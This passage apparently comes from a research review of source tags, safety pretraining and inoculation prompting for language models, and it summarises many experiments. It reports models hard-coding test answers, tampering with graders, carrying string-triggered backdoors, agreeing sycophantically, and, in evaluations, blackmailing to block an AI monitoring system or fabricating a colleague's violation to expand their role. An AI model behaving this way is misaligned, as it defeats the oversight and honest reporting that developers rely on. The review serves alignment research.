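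The researchers generated each sentence from one of 32 grammars, defined by five choices, each between two sets of rules. The tags showed one, three or all five of these choices and appeared on half of the training sentences. Another model trained without tags. In the test, every model was given the beginning of a sentence, without a tag, and had to complete it grammatically. The table gives the share of correct completions.

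| Choices revealed by the tags | First 5 tokens given | First 10 tokens | First 25 tokens | First 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Detailed tags severely hurt performance on very short prompts but were mostly harmless or slightly helpful on longer ones. Probes suggest this is because the models needed more text to work out the source. After five tokens, the activations of models trained with detailed tags contained almost no usable information about which grammar was in use, but most of this deficit disappeared after 50 or 100 tokens. In terms of the mixture formula, the models had learned how to continue a sentence from a known source, but were slow to identify the source. Without tags at test time, the average loss was about the same for all the models,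 so a developer who looked only at that would have missed the problem.

These results are compatible with Gao and colleagues' benchmark gains, since most of their benchmark prompts included five worked examples, which gave the model plenty of context. MeCo also ends with a training phase without tags, which could restore some of the missing skill, whereas Higuchi and colleagues mixed tagged and untagged sentences throughout training.

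If the same pattern occurs in real text, a model pretrained with detailed source tags might be slow to recognise that a short, unlabelled passage comes from a novel or a conspiracy website. That would be a serious drawback for separating mention from endorsement, because people often ask assistants short questions. But the evidence for this is weak, because it comes from small models completing strings from an artificial grammar.

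### Learning which sources to trust

Toxicity scores measure what a model writes after a tag, not whether the tag changes how much the model learns from a text during training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found early evidence that a tag can have this effect. In their experiment with random tags, a model made more use of new definitions if they carried a tag that had previously marked reliable ones.

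Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found that the effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters, so experiments on very small models could miss it. It also appeared in models they trained from scratch. During training, the model predicted definitions with the reliable and unreliable tags equally well, but it relied more on the reliable ones when it answered questions. This is direct evidence that a model can have equal loss on two texts without believing them equally.

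However, the effect largely disappeared unless the famous person's name came last in the definitions. The puzzling advantage of a completely new tag over the reliable one on direct questions also disappeared when the researchers combined both stages of training. Real pretraining is more like the combined version, since it mixes sources and the evidence about their reliability throughout.

Models may also learn which sources are reliable without any tags. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that a model groups writers with shared features into personas and uses these groups to separate true statements from false ones. The paper reports supporting evidence from language models and from an artificial setup. Such a persona would act as the source $s$ in the mixture formula, except that the model would have to infer it from the writing. This might help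 explain why disclaimers on synthetic documents failed. Those documents imitated textbooks and news articles, so their style suggested a reliable writer despite the warning.

A more recent experiment shows that a model can learn a rule about a tag and apply it to new claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted a model that would accept any claim a researcher put inside a "facts" tag, so that they could test its behaviour in situations that don't exist. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, and before each document they put a tag stating its claim. They then put new false claims in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning the tag. On simple questions, the rate was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

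The model trained with tags kept most of its ability to tell real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts or a made-up river. Models that Sutradhar and Roger trained on a single false claim without a tag lost this ability. This is consistent with tags stopping false documents from distorting a model's wider picture of the world. But the researchers also mixed in true claims and ordinary instructions with answers from the original model, so the tags may not explain all of the difference.

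The new claims also behaved less like firm beliefs. When challenged, the model gave them up more readily than standard SDF models gave up theirs. Slocum and colleagues found something similar for claims in a prompt.

### Tags compared with rewriting and filtering

A tag leaves the harmful text unchanged. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined tags with methods that remove or transform the text. They used classifiers to score web pages for harm from 0 to 5, then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on several versions of the data.

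One version kept only pages that scored 0. The next added rewrites of pages that scored 1 to 3, which preserved the information but explained why it was sensitive. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. A further version turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and another added articles that drew moral lessons from those dialogues.

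Maini and colleagues then gave every model the same training as an assistant, including safety examples, after which all the models complied with almost no harmful requests. Differences appeared once they fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics problems, which often weakens safety training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
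|---|---|
| Unfiltered pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Full method, including tags | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model somewhat worse. Maini and colleagues think this is because the model had never seen harmful material and so had not learned how to respond to it. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing most discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices, but they removed different text and measured different behaviour. In both studies, adding examples of a good response worked better than removal alone.

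The study's rewriting results are the most relevant to mention. Replacing the missing pages with careful discussions of the same subjects cut the success rate by about ten percentage points. The researchers instructed the rewriting model to make every sentence safe to read on its own, which a disclaimer doesn't do. This may be why rewriting worked better than disclaimers had in other studies, though here too the tests measured compliance with requests, not belief. The refusals and moral lessons are less relevant because they directly train the model in the behaviour the researchers wanted.

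Korbak and colleagues used a good tag to direct what the model writes, whereas Maini and colleagues used a warning tag to steer it away from text it recognises as harmful. They inserted the warning tag at random positions in harmful training text, in numbers equal to 5% of the text's length, and never put it in safe text. The model therefore learned to predict the tag when a passage turned harmful. Their method, Safe Beam Search, uses these predictions during generation. At each step, it considers several continuations, discards the half after which the tag is most likely to come next, and chooses among the rest in the usual way.

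Maini and colleagues also argue that tags need to be present from pretraining. Their model with tags in pretraining complied with about 8% of harmful requests, compared with about 30% for a model that had ordinary pretraining and tags only in fine-tuning. But the 8% matches the result for the full method, so that model was presumably also trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons. Those had lowered the rate to 20% without tags, so they could account for much of the gap. Korbak and colleagues' comparison of early and late tagging is better controlled, because it varied only how much of the training used tags, but their models were less than a tenth of the size.

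## Does requesting bad behaviour during fine-tuning keep it from becoming a habit?

In most experiments it does. When the training examples that show an unwanted trait also contain an instruction asking for it, the fine-tuned model usually shows the trait much less when the instruction is removed. Researchers call this method inoculation prompting. How well it works depends heavily on the wording of the instruction, and the results from reinforcement learning are mixed.

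The models that Korbak and colleagues pretrained with tags needed a good tag in the prompt to stay polite, whereas an inoculated model should behave well when the developer adds nothing to the prompt. Inoculation is therefore a more direct test of endorsement.

### Asking for the trait

Tan and colleagues and another group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), arrived at the method independently, and both called their papers *Inoculation Prompting*. The procedure has five steps:

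1. The developer identifies a trait in the training data that the model shouldn't learn, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the problem.
2. The developer writes an instruction that asks for this trait and adds it to the training examples, leaving the assistant's responses as they were.
3. The model trains on these examples with the ordinary loss.
4. The developer removes the instruction and uses the model with normal prompts.
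5. The developer tests the model on new prompts, both for the unwanted trait and for whatever the data was supposed to teach. A model that had learned nothing at all would pass the test for the unwanted trait.

An inoculation instruction looks much like a warning label, since both are a sentence or two in front of text that the model shouldn't imitate. The difference is that the instruction makes the bad response the expected one. To see why this matters, let $z$ be the score a model gives to the correct next token before it converts its scores into probabilities, and let $p$ be the resulting probability. The strength with which a training step pushes this score up is

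$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

Suppose a model gives the first word of a Spanish answer a probability of 0.02 after a question in English. Adding the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the prompt might raise that probability to 0.95. The push from training on the answer, which is one minus the probability, then falls from 0.98 to 0.05, so the example does much less to make the model speak Spanish.

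Warning a model that a document is false does little to help it predict which false claim comes next. Slocum and colleagues' instruction to pretend asked the model to state the false claims, unlike even their longer disclaimer, and in chats it kept the model from believing them where warnings had failed. Similarly, requests that said insecure code was for a class kept training on that code from causing emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues regard these requests as a form of inoculation.

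### Capital letters without Spanish

In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the worked answers to short mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. They discarded any rewrites that failed a correctness check and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the rest. They then gave the model 100 prompts from a collection of general conversations. Without inoculation during fine-tuning, it answered these in capitalised Spanish too.

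The training responses were all in Spanish and in capitals. When every example carried the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model almost never spoke Spanish but still often used capitals. When the instruction was to capitalise instead, the model spoke Spanish in ordinary lettering. So the models had separated two traits that always appeared together in the training data.

The separation wasn't perfect, because GPT-4.1 used capitals less after the Spanish instruction than after ordinary fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues could not explain why. They repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B with 2,000 examples and tested the model with two system prompts that didn't mention language or capitals. The table gives the share of answers that showed exactly one of the two traits.

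| Instruction in training | Test prompt | Capitalised English | Uncapitalised Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | "You are a helpful assistant." | 1% | 3% |
| No inoculation | The same, plus "Be concise." | 2% | 0% |
| Speak Spanish | "You are a helpful assistant." | 35% | 4% |
| Speak Spanish | The same, plus "Be concise." | 75% | 0% |
| Use capitals | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0% | 100% |
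| Use capitals | The same, plus "Be concise." | 0% | 96% |

Inoculating against capitals worked almost perfectly. Inoculating against Spanish was much more sensitive to the test prompt, where adding two words raised the share of capitalised English answers from 35% to 75%. The other answers could have been ordinary English or capitalised Spanish, so we can't tell from these figures whether the model had failed to learn the capitals or failed to drop the Spanish.

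The researchers also looked at the probabilities the model gave to possible answers, which can reveal a tendency too weak to show up in the answers themselves. They asked questions with one-word answers, such as the common name for H2O. As training under the Spanish instruction went on, "WATER" became very likely, while the probability of "Agua" soon stopped rising. The model was evidently learning a general tendency to capitalise, and a much weaker one to speak Spanish.

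In practice, a developer may know that only part of a dataset is bad. Tan and colleagues simulated this with a dataset in which half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added the Spanish instruction to the Spanish half and left the French half alone, the model reliably answered in French.

### One instruction against malice

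The same method works against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues used three datasets that cause it: the insecure code, examples of the assistant gaming the scoring of minor tasks, and the unpopular tastes in art and music. They added the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." to every example. After fine-tuning, they removed the prompt and asked the models the eight open-ended questions that Betley and colleagues had used, 100 times each.

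The inoculated models gave far fewer misaligned answers on all three datasets. For insecure code, such answers became very rare but did not disappear. The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-32B, where fine-tuning without inoculation had caused less misalignment. Tan and colleagues originally wrote in their title that inoculation can "suppress" a trait, but they changed the verb to "reduce", which describes the results better, in the version published at ICLR in 2026.

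The instruction worked even on the unpopular tastes, which involve no malice. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still treats such answers as signs of ill intent. If so, the instruction would explain that intent, and training would be less likely to change the model's usual character.

Even without the instruction, inoculated models kept their narrow habits of writing insecure code, gaming tasks like those in the training data and expressing unpopular tastes. Tan and colleagues think this may be because they had asked the models for malice rather than for these specific behaviours. But inoculation made models trained on the gamed tasks much less likely to cheat on more realistic programming problems. Inoculated models also scored about the same as ordinarily fine-tuned ones on two tests of general knowledge.

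So a developer who inoculates a model against malice gets one that shows little malice but may still write flawed code for every customer. Whether that is acceptable depends on why the developer wanted the data.

### Instructions that failed

Any change of prompt between training and use might weaken what a model has learned, regardless of the prompt's content. To test this, Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with four different prompts. The request for malice prevented emergent misalignment, and so did a longer prompt stating that the assistant's code often contains a subtle error. A meaningless string did not prevent it, and neither did a placebo that kept most of the longer prompt's wording but replaced the part about errors with the remark that users often ask for code.

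Wichers and colleagues got similar results with instructions such as "Do not write any code in C#", which did much less to prevent cheating than instructions that asked for cheating. A later analysis by Riché and Warncke attributes part of inoculation's effect to training under any fixed prompt. But the placebo result suggests this part is small for insecure code, because the placebo was as fixed as the instruction that worked.

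Small changes in wording can greatly change the effect. Telling GPT-4.1 "You are malicious" while training it on insecure code brought misalignment close to zero, but "You are evil" had much less effect. The meanings of the words don't obviously explain the difference.

The instruction also has to match how the behaviour appears in the data. Tan and colleagues made a dataset of 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 secure ones, in which every request for an insecure program contained an odd string of characters. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a model with a backdoor, meaning that it was misaligned only when the string was present. Simply asking the model to be malicious during training did little to prevent this. An instruction to be malicious only when the user's message contained an unusual token worked, even though it didn't identify the token. A vaguer instruction, which mentioned only unusual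 behaviour in response to an unusual token, also worked.

A preliminary result on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's preferences from data that seem unrelated to them, doesn't fit the idea that the instruction has to ask for the trait. Tan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write about 30,000 lists of random numbers. A copy trained on the lists named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%. Training with an instruction to love owls prevented the increase. An instruction to hate owls also prevented it, but an instruction to love birds did not. Tan and colleagues suspect that the numbers had made the word "owl" more prominent. If so, an instruction can work by bringing the word to mind, whether it tells the model to love owls or hate them.

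### Alice and Bob

Tan and colleagues tested whether inoculation relies on what the model already knows. They used names, because a name doesn't indicate a language until the model has learned something about the person. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in capitals when the system prompt was "You are Alice." and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob." Other examples trained it to keep giving its ordinary English answers under a standard prompt.

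They then trained it further on answers in capitalised Spanish. When the prompt "You are Bob." accompanied every answer, it limited the spread of Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice." should have done the same for capitals, but its effect was weaker. The model's average log-probability for answers in uncapitalised Spanish levelled off at about −5, a probability of less than 1%. The researchers found no explanation for the difference between the two names.

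A second version of the experiment gave a cleaner result. Alice spoke German, Bob spoke Spanish, and the further training used only German answers. When those answers followed a standard assistant prompt, the model began to speak German as Bob too. It continued to speak Spanish as Bob when the training prompt was "You are Alice." or an explicit instruction to speak German.

Tan and colleagues also skipped the first stage and trained a fresh model on the German answers with the prompt "You are Alice." That model spoke German even as Bob. The name had kept Bob speaking Spanish only because the model had already learned that Alice speaks German. Similarly, requesting malice in ordinary inoculation presumably works because the model learned in pretraining how malicious speakers behave.

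### Keeping a skill while dropping a habit

Many of Tan and colleagues' datasets contained little that a developer would want a model to learn. Wichers and colleagues chose four tasks where a model learns both something useful and something unwanted from the same examples.

| Task and model | Wanted | Unwanted | Example of an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, Qwen2-7B | Correct code | Hard-coding the answer to the visible test | "Your code should only work on the provided test case" |
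| Restaurant reviews, Llama 3 8B | Accurate ratings | Higher ratings whenever a review mentions ambience | "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews" |
| Greatest common divisors, Gemma 2B | Correct arithmetic | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | "Behave as if the above solution is correct" |
| Replies on a debating forum, Qwen2-7B | Persuasive replies | Insults | "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post" |

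In the programming task, every training solution was a cheat that returned exactly the value the visible test expected and would fail other tests. Two of the four inoculation instructions still produced a model that solved more problems correctly than the original model. Wichers and colleagues think the model still learned to follow instructions and write valid Python from the cheating examples. When half the examples were honest, all four instructions produced a model that solved more problems correctly than the original.

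For the restaurant reviews, the researchers selected the training data so that reviews mentioning ambience always had a rating of 3 or 4 out of 4 and all others had 2 or less. The test data reversed this, so a model that relied on ambience would do badly. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the skewed data. An instruction that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, did much worse than one that named ambience.

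Not all of these instructions requested the unwanted behaviour. The one in the table states that reviews with the ambience label have better ratings, and it worked better than telling the model to rate them higher. That supports the idea that the instruction works by making the training answer predictable, which either a command or a true statement about the data can do.

The method can be fragile, as the arithmetic task showed. In training, the user always proposed a correct answer and the assistant praised it, so the model learned to agree with users in general. Adding the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" during training made the model agree less with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced the model's praise but generally didn't reduce its agreement with wrong answers.

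On the debating forum, four of five instructions reduced harassment more than asking for a respectful reply at test time. The exception was an instruction to write a response that would "trigger a moderation API", an automatic filter for abusive posts. More strongly worded instructions generally worked better.

A developer who doesn't know which examples are bad might add the instruction to good data too. Wichers and colleagues added it to clean versions of all four datasets and found no significant loss of performance on the tasks, although the model trained on clean forum replies became worse at following instructions. They also report preliminary signs that inoculation weakens with longer training in the programming and forum tasks, perhaps because training gradually changes how the model interprets the instruction.

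### Choosing an instruction

Since wording matters so much, it would be useful to identify a good instruction without training a model for each candidate. Wichers and colleagues proposed trying each instruction on the original model and choosing the one that best elicits the unwanted trait, a rule they also derive from a mathematical model.

The researchers measured how strongly each instruction elicited the trait before training and how well it inoculated the model against the trait afterwards. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for the forum replies, and 0.57 for both the arithmetic task and a version of the programming task that used the model Mixtral. A correlation of 0.90 means that elicitation accounts for about 81% of the variation in inoculation between instructions, and 0.57 means about 32%. The comparisons also included neutral and irrelevant instructions,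 so some of the correlation probably reflects the obvious difference between asking for the trait and asking for something else.

The rule worked well for ruling out bad instructions in the arithmetic task. Every instruction that failed to make the original model more sycophantic also failed to inoculate. However, three instructions that strongly elicited sycophancy also inoculated poorly.

The rule doesn't hold when the original model can't follow the instruction. None of the instructions made Qwen2-7B cheat on the programming problems before training, because it was a base model that had never learned to follow instructions, but some of them still inoculated it very well. Putting an example of a cheating solution in Mixtral's prompt also elicited no cheating before training, yet it was among the better ways to inoculate that model. Eliciting the behaviour before training is therefore a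 helpful sign that an instruction will work, but not a requirement, perhaps because a model can learn the link between the instruction and the behaviour early in fine-tuning.

Safety training can cause a similar problem. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions meant to elicit bad medical advice or broad misalignment often failed, possibly because the original models refused harmful requests. After trying ten rephrasings, the researchers found that asking the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor" elicited more misalignment. The rule would favour this instruction, since a model that won't misbehave as a helpful assistant may still agree to play a villain.

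### Results on larger models

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, repeated three of Wichers and colleagues' tasks on models with 27 to 32 billion parameters and added the dataset of gamed tasks. Their baseline was stratified inoculation, a variant from *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) that leaves the instruction out of a small number of clean examples to help preserve wanted traits. The table shows how often or how strongly the unwanted trait appeared under prompts that didn't ask for it. The number before each arrow is for ordinary fine-tuning, and the number after it is for stratified inoculation.

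| Unwanted trait | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 4 31B | OLMo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming minor tasks (score out of 100) | 78 → 17 | 81 → 18 | 44 → 31 |
| Hard-coding test answers | 96% → 5% | 99% → 5% | 87% → 6% |
| Agreeing with wrong arithmetic | 30% → 18% | not included | 15% → 15% |
| Harassment in forum replies (score out of 100) | 25 → 18 | 23 → 20 | 9 → 20 |

The fall in hard-coding is impressive, and the models still wrote correct code for 60% to 67% of the problems. But the clean examples demonstrate proper responses to prompts that don't request cheating, so they could account for a good part of the improvement, and their effect is hard to separate from the instruction's.

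Inoculation did much less to reduce sycophancy and harassment, and harassment in OLMo more than doubled. The forum task may not be a fair test at this scale, because fine-tuning destroyed the models' persuasiveness with every method. The arithmetic task didn't have this problem, although OLMo started with little sycophancy to remove. Inoculation that works on a model with 2 billion parameters doesn't necessarily work as well on a larger one.

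### Training on the model's own answers

The experiments so far used fixed answers that someone else had written. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it writes itself, so an instruction to cheat affects which answers it produces as well as what it learns from them. The instruction may cause the model to discover cheating sooner and cheat more often.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that inoculation could still work here. When a system prompt presented reward hacking as acceptable during training, the model learned to cheat without becoming broadly misaligned. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, built an open version of this experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. They gave 103 programming problems incorrect tests, so an honest solution would usually fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected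 answers, and its prompt described both tricks.

Jose and Stastny compared ordinary training with training under two inoculation instructions. In one, they told the model that its "only goal" was to pass the grading script. In the other, they asked it to cheat whenever possible, explained that this would help the developers find weaknesses, and called cheating helpful and aligned in this case. In five runs of ordinary training, models that learned to cheat ended up cheating nearly every time.

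The researchers measured broader misalignment on ten scales. Eight were based on conversations in which another model tried to provoke misconduct. Of the other two, one tested whether the model would blackmail someone to stop the installation of an AI monitoring system, and the other tested whether it would fabricate a legal violation by a human colleague to expand its own role at a trading firm. Models that learned to cheat without inoculation became more misaligned, while those trained with inoculation scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

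However, there was little misalignment to prevent. Without the monitoring test, ordinary training on the flawed problems raised the average score only from 0.265 to 0.298. The result agrees with Anthropic's, but the effect is small and comes from one model.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, had less success with other open models. In their tests, the instruction that asked the model to cheat led to the highest average misalignment, whereas inoculation should reduce it. A reader commented on their post that most of the rates were low and the error bars wide, and the researchers agreed that little could be concluded. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes the misalignment in Golechha, Black and Bloom's study as inconsistent across models and runs, and reports no misaligned persona in its own experiments. It is hard to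 learn how to prevent misalignment in a setting where cheating doesn't reliably cause it.

Inoculation can also target the cheating itself. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles where a model could tamper with the program checking its answer. Two Qwen models were trained with an extra sentence in the prompt, "If you do this without errors, the test will pass perfectly". They exploited the loophole almost every time with the sentence present, but almost never when it was removed at test time. The paper interprets this as evidence that the models hadn't deeply internalised the cheating. But the removed text also pointed to the loophole, so the models could have stopped cheating partly because nothing reminded them of it.

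Azarbal and colleagues (2025) use a method called recontextualisation to avoid encouraging bad answers. As Africa and Holmes describe it, the model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them under a prompt that permits it. For example, a model might write code after the instruction "Solve the problem honestly" and train on the same code with the instruction changed to "Do whatever passes the tests". The honest instruction should reduce cheating, and any cheating that remains appears in training as a response to permission. Tan and colleagues describe Azarbal and colleagues' results as evidence that this can reduce specification gaming, also called reward hacking.

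According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic used inoculation in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite a 2026 study by Wong and colleagues that found inoculation only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

### Can documents replace the instruction?

An inoculation instruction has to be in the prompt during the training it is meant to affect. Jose and Stastny asked whether a developer could train the same message into the model beforehand, so that it would also apply to later training outside the developer's control. They generated about 56,000 synthetic documents (200 million tokens) that portray reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. One is a fictional magazine essay dated 2035 on how AI companies learned to value systems that find loopholes.

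After training on the documents, Llama 3.3 70B spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended this view when challenged, and rated its own cheating solutions more highly than the original model did. But after the same reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five ordinary runs. Part of this gap existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents alone made the model do badly on the monitoring test. Excluding that test, its score rose from 0.298 to 0.432 during reinforcement learning, about four times the rise in the original model.

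Adding an inoculation instruction during training still prevented misalignment in the model that had read the documents, although the milder instruction about passing the grading script was unreliable. The idea that cheating is acceptable here therefore prevented misalignment when it was given as an instruction, but not when it was a belief that the model could state and defend.

The documents may not have expressed quite the same idea. The magazine essay praises systems that find loopholes and report them to their developers, whereas the model in training exploited loopholes without reporting them. A model that adopted the essay's view could still classify its own behaviour as dishonest. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that documents about the specific tricks might have worked better, and that they trained only LoRA adapters on one model.

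They favour a different explanation, that documents can create new associations more easily than they can break old ones. To test this, they trained the model on about 19,000 documents claiming that AI systems that cheat also tend to judge actions by their consequences. After learning to cheat, this model gave more consequence-based answers to ethical questions, though learning to cheat had no such effect on the original model. Documents can therefore influence what a model learns from later training. The link between cheating and bad character, which the model presumably acquired in pretraining, was harder to change.

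Tice and colleagues found that pretraining on documents about well-behaved AI failed to protect models from emergent misalignment, so it doesn't replace inoculation. But developers can use both. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested inoculation on two models with this kind of pretraining and one without, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The effect of inoculation differed by no more than three percentage points across the three models, with either a weak or a strong instruction.

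## Does the unwanted behaviour stay tied to the training instruction?

The unwanted behaviour does not reliably stay tied to the training instruction. An inoculated model should show the unwanted trait only when a prompt asks for it. In several experiments, however, the trait also appeared under prompts that merely resembled the training instruction, and sometimes under prompts that forbade it. Researchers call it leakage when a trait appears under prompts that don't request it.

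Inoculation leaves the bad examples in the training data, so the model still learns from them. The developer hopes it will learn to misbehave only when told to, but the examples fit other rules equally well, such as misbehaving whenever the prompt begins in a certain way. A model that writes in capitals only on request has not endorsed writing in capitals. If it also does so when told not to, the training instruction has failed to limit the behaviour to prompts that ask for it.

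### Prompts that bring the trait back

Tan and colleagues found that new system prompts could bring back inoculated traits relatively easily. They were surprised that a model inoculated during training on insecure code gave broadly misaligned answers after a one-sentence prompt about the code it writes. They quote this prompt as "You write insecure code" in their introduction, but as "You write secure code" in the section on the result. Only the second version contradicts what the model learned to do. With either version, the result is evidence of leakage, because the prompt was not part of the training and did not ask for malice.

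Dubiński and colleagues found a similar effect from requests for class materials in their work on the classroom dataset. They also tested inoculation prompting and, according to *Inoculation Adapters*, found that prompts similar in form to the inoculation instruction could bring misalignment back, even when their literal meaning was harmless or the opposite of the instruction's. Misalignment also remained, but appeared only in particular contexts, when the bad examples were mixed with harmless ones or the model was fine-tuned on harmless data afterwards.

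*Inoculation Adapters* reports a more systematic test in three experiments. In the most innocuous one, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on answers in capitalised French, with the instruction "You write every response in ALL CAPS." They wanted the model to learn French but not capitals. After training, they tried several kinds of system prompt that don't ask for capitals:

- Negation: "You do not write every response in ALL CAPS."
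- Similar structure: "You write every response in italics."
- Shared words: a description of a graphic designer who works with capitalised headings.
- Related subject: a description of someone who writes advertising slogans.

For comparison, they also used no system prompt and prompts on unrelated subjects, such as astronomy. The other two experiments trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports and measured broader misalignment. Across the three experiments, the unwanted trait leaked to prompts of all four kinds. The instruction to play a villain, which had elicited the most misalignment before training, produced similar leakage, so a stronger instruction doesn't solve the problem.

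### What the model would have done anyway

A prompt can bring out a trait without training having created the link. A model playing a creative-writing coach will probably write more poetically than usual whether or not anybody has fine-tuned it. *Inoculation Adapters* therefore defines the strength of a trigger as

$$S(P) = [U_T(P) - U_T(N)] - [U_M(P) - U_M(N)]$$

Here $U_T(P)$ is how strongly the trained model shows the unwanted trait under prompt $P$, and $U_M(P)$ is the same measure before training. $N$ is a neutral prompt, "You are a helpful assistant." Suppose the coaching prompt raises the trained model's score for poetic style from 10 to 40, and the untrained model's from 5 to 25. The trigger's strength is the trained model's rise of 30 points minus the untrained model's rise of 20, which is 10.

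The researchers plotted uncorrected scores and left readers to make this comparison, which changes the conclusion in some cases. In an experiment with poetic style as the unwanted trait, inoculation created no clear new trigger, because prompts about creative writing already made the untrained model more poetic and training increased this only slightly.

Ordinary fine-tuning may also cause the behaviour. The researchers found that prompts openly requesting the unwanted trait brought it out in inoculated models and, to a lesser extent, in models trained only on safe answers. Inoculation can't explain the trait in models that were never inoculated. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning of any kind removes some of a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

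*Don't Inoculate Everything* fine-tuned OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, only on prudent financial advice full of technical terms. On questions unrelated to finance, 17.4% of the model's coherent answers were harmful, compared with 3.3% before training. Only about a fifth of its answers were coherent enough to count, so the increase may be more a sign that training damaged the model than that it made the model malicious. Still, someone who saw only the 17.4% figure might have wrongly blamed bad training data.

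### Would any change of prompt do the same?

Riché and Warncke raise a different objection to the evidence for inoculation. They argue that training under any fixed prompt can tie whatever the model learns, including traits the prompt doesn't mention, to features of that prompt. Removing the prompt at test time would then weaken everything the model had learned, and some of the apparent benefit would arise because the training generally failed to carry over to a new context.

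In one experiment in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, a model evidently tied a behaviour to an instruction that didn't mention it. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on data that was 90% capitalised French, with an instruction that asked for capitals but didn't mention French. The other 10% had prompts that didn't ask for capitals, and answers that were neither French nor capitalised. Under an ordinary prompt, the trained model scored about 2 out of 100 for French, no more than before training. When the researchers instead used French answers without capitals for the 10%, the score was between 61 and 69. The link between French and the capitals instruction evidently depended on the 10% containing no French.

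The change of prompt doesn't necessarily explain most of inoculation's effect. In another of the paper's experiments, the wanted trait was stating how confident the model was in its answer, and the unwanted trait was poetic style. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, inoculation lowered the score for poetic style from 67.4 to 16.4, a fall of 51 points. It also lowered the score for stating confidence, from 83.4 to 67.9. If losing the training prompt weakened both traits equally, it would account for about 15 of the 51 points. This estimate is rough because the two traits may not be equally sensitive to a change of prompt. In the experiment with French and capitals, inoculation raised the score for French from 32.0 to 52.9, which a general weakening can't explain.

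Like the placebo result from Tan and colleagues, these figures suggest that the change of prompt has a limited effect. Riché and Warncke's objection is still a good reason to measure the wanted trait alongside the unwanted one, because a method that suppresses both equally has only made the training less effective.

### Removing an adapter instead of a prompt

If the trouble is that ordinary prompts can resemble the instruction, one solution is to supply the trait during training by some means other than words. *Inoculation Adapters* does this with LoRA adapters, the small weight corrections that many of the earlier experiments trained. The method has three steps:

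1. Train one adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait. These can come from a different source than the main training data.
2. Freeze this inoculation adapter, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the data that contains both traits.
3. Discard the inoculation adapter and keep the second one.

In step 2, each adapted weight matrix $W$ becomes

$$W + B_u A_u + B_t A_t$$

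where $B_u A_u$ is the frozen inoculation adapter and $B_t A_t$ is the task adapter, the only part that changes. Because the frozen part already makes the model show the unwanted trait, the task adapter has less to gain from learning it. The finished model uses $W + B_t A_t$. Any link between the trait and the inoculation adapter may still exist, but users can't activate it by typing something similar, much as they couldn't write to the separate channel in Castillo and colleagues' model.

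With this basic version, the researchers observed no new triggers in the three experiments where inoculation prompts had leaked. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for triggers they had not thought of by holding 20 ten-turn conversations with each of several models from the two extreme-sports experiments. They pooled the 50 user messages that had worked best against each model and tried them on all the models. These messages did not make models trained with inoculation adapters significantly more misaligned than the original model. The researchers call this weak evidence that the triggers are gone, which seems right for a search of that size.

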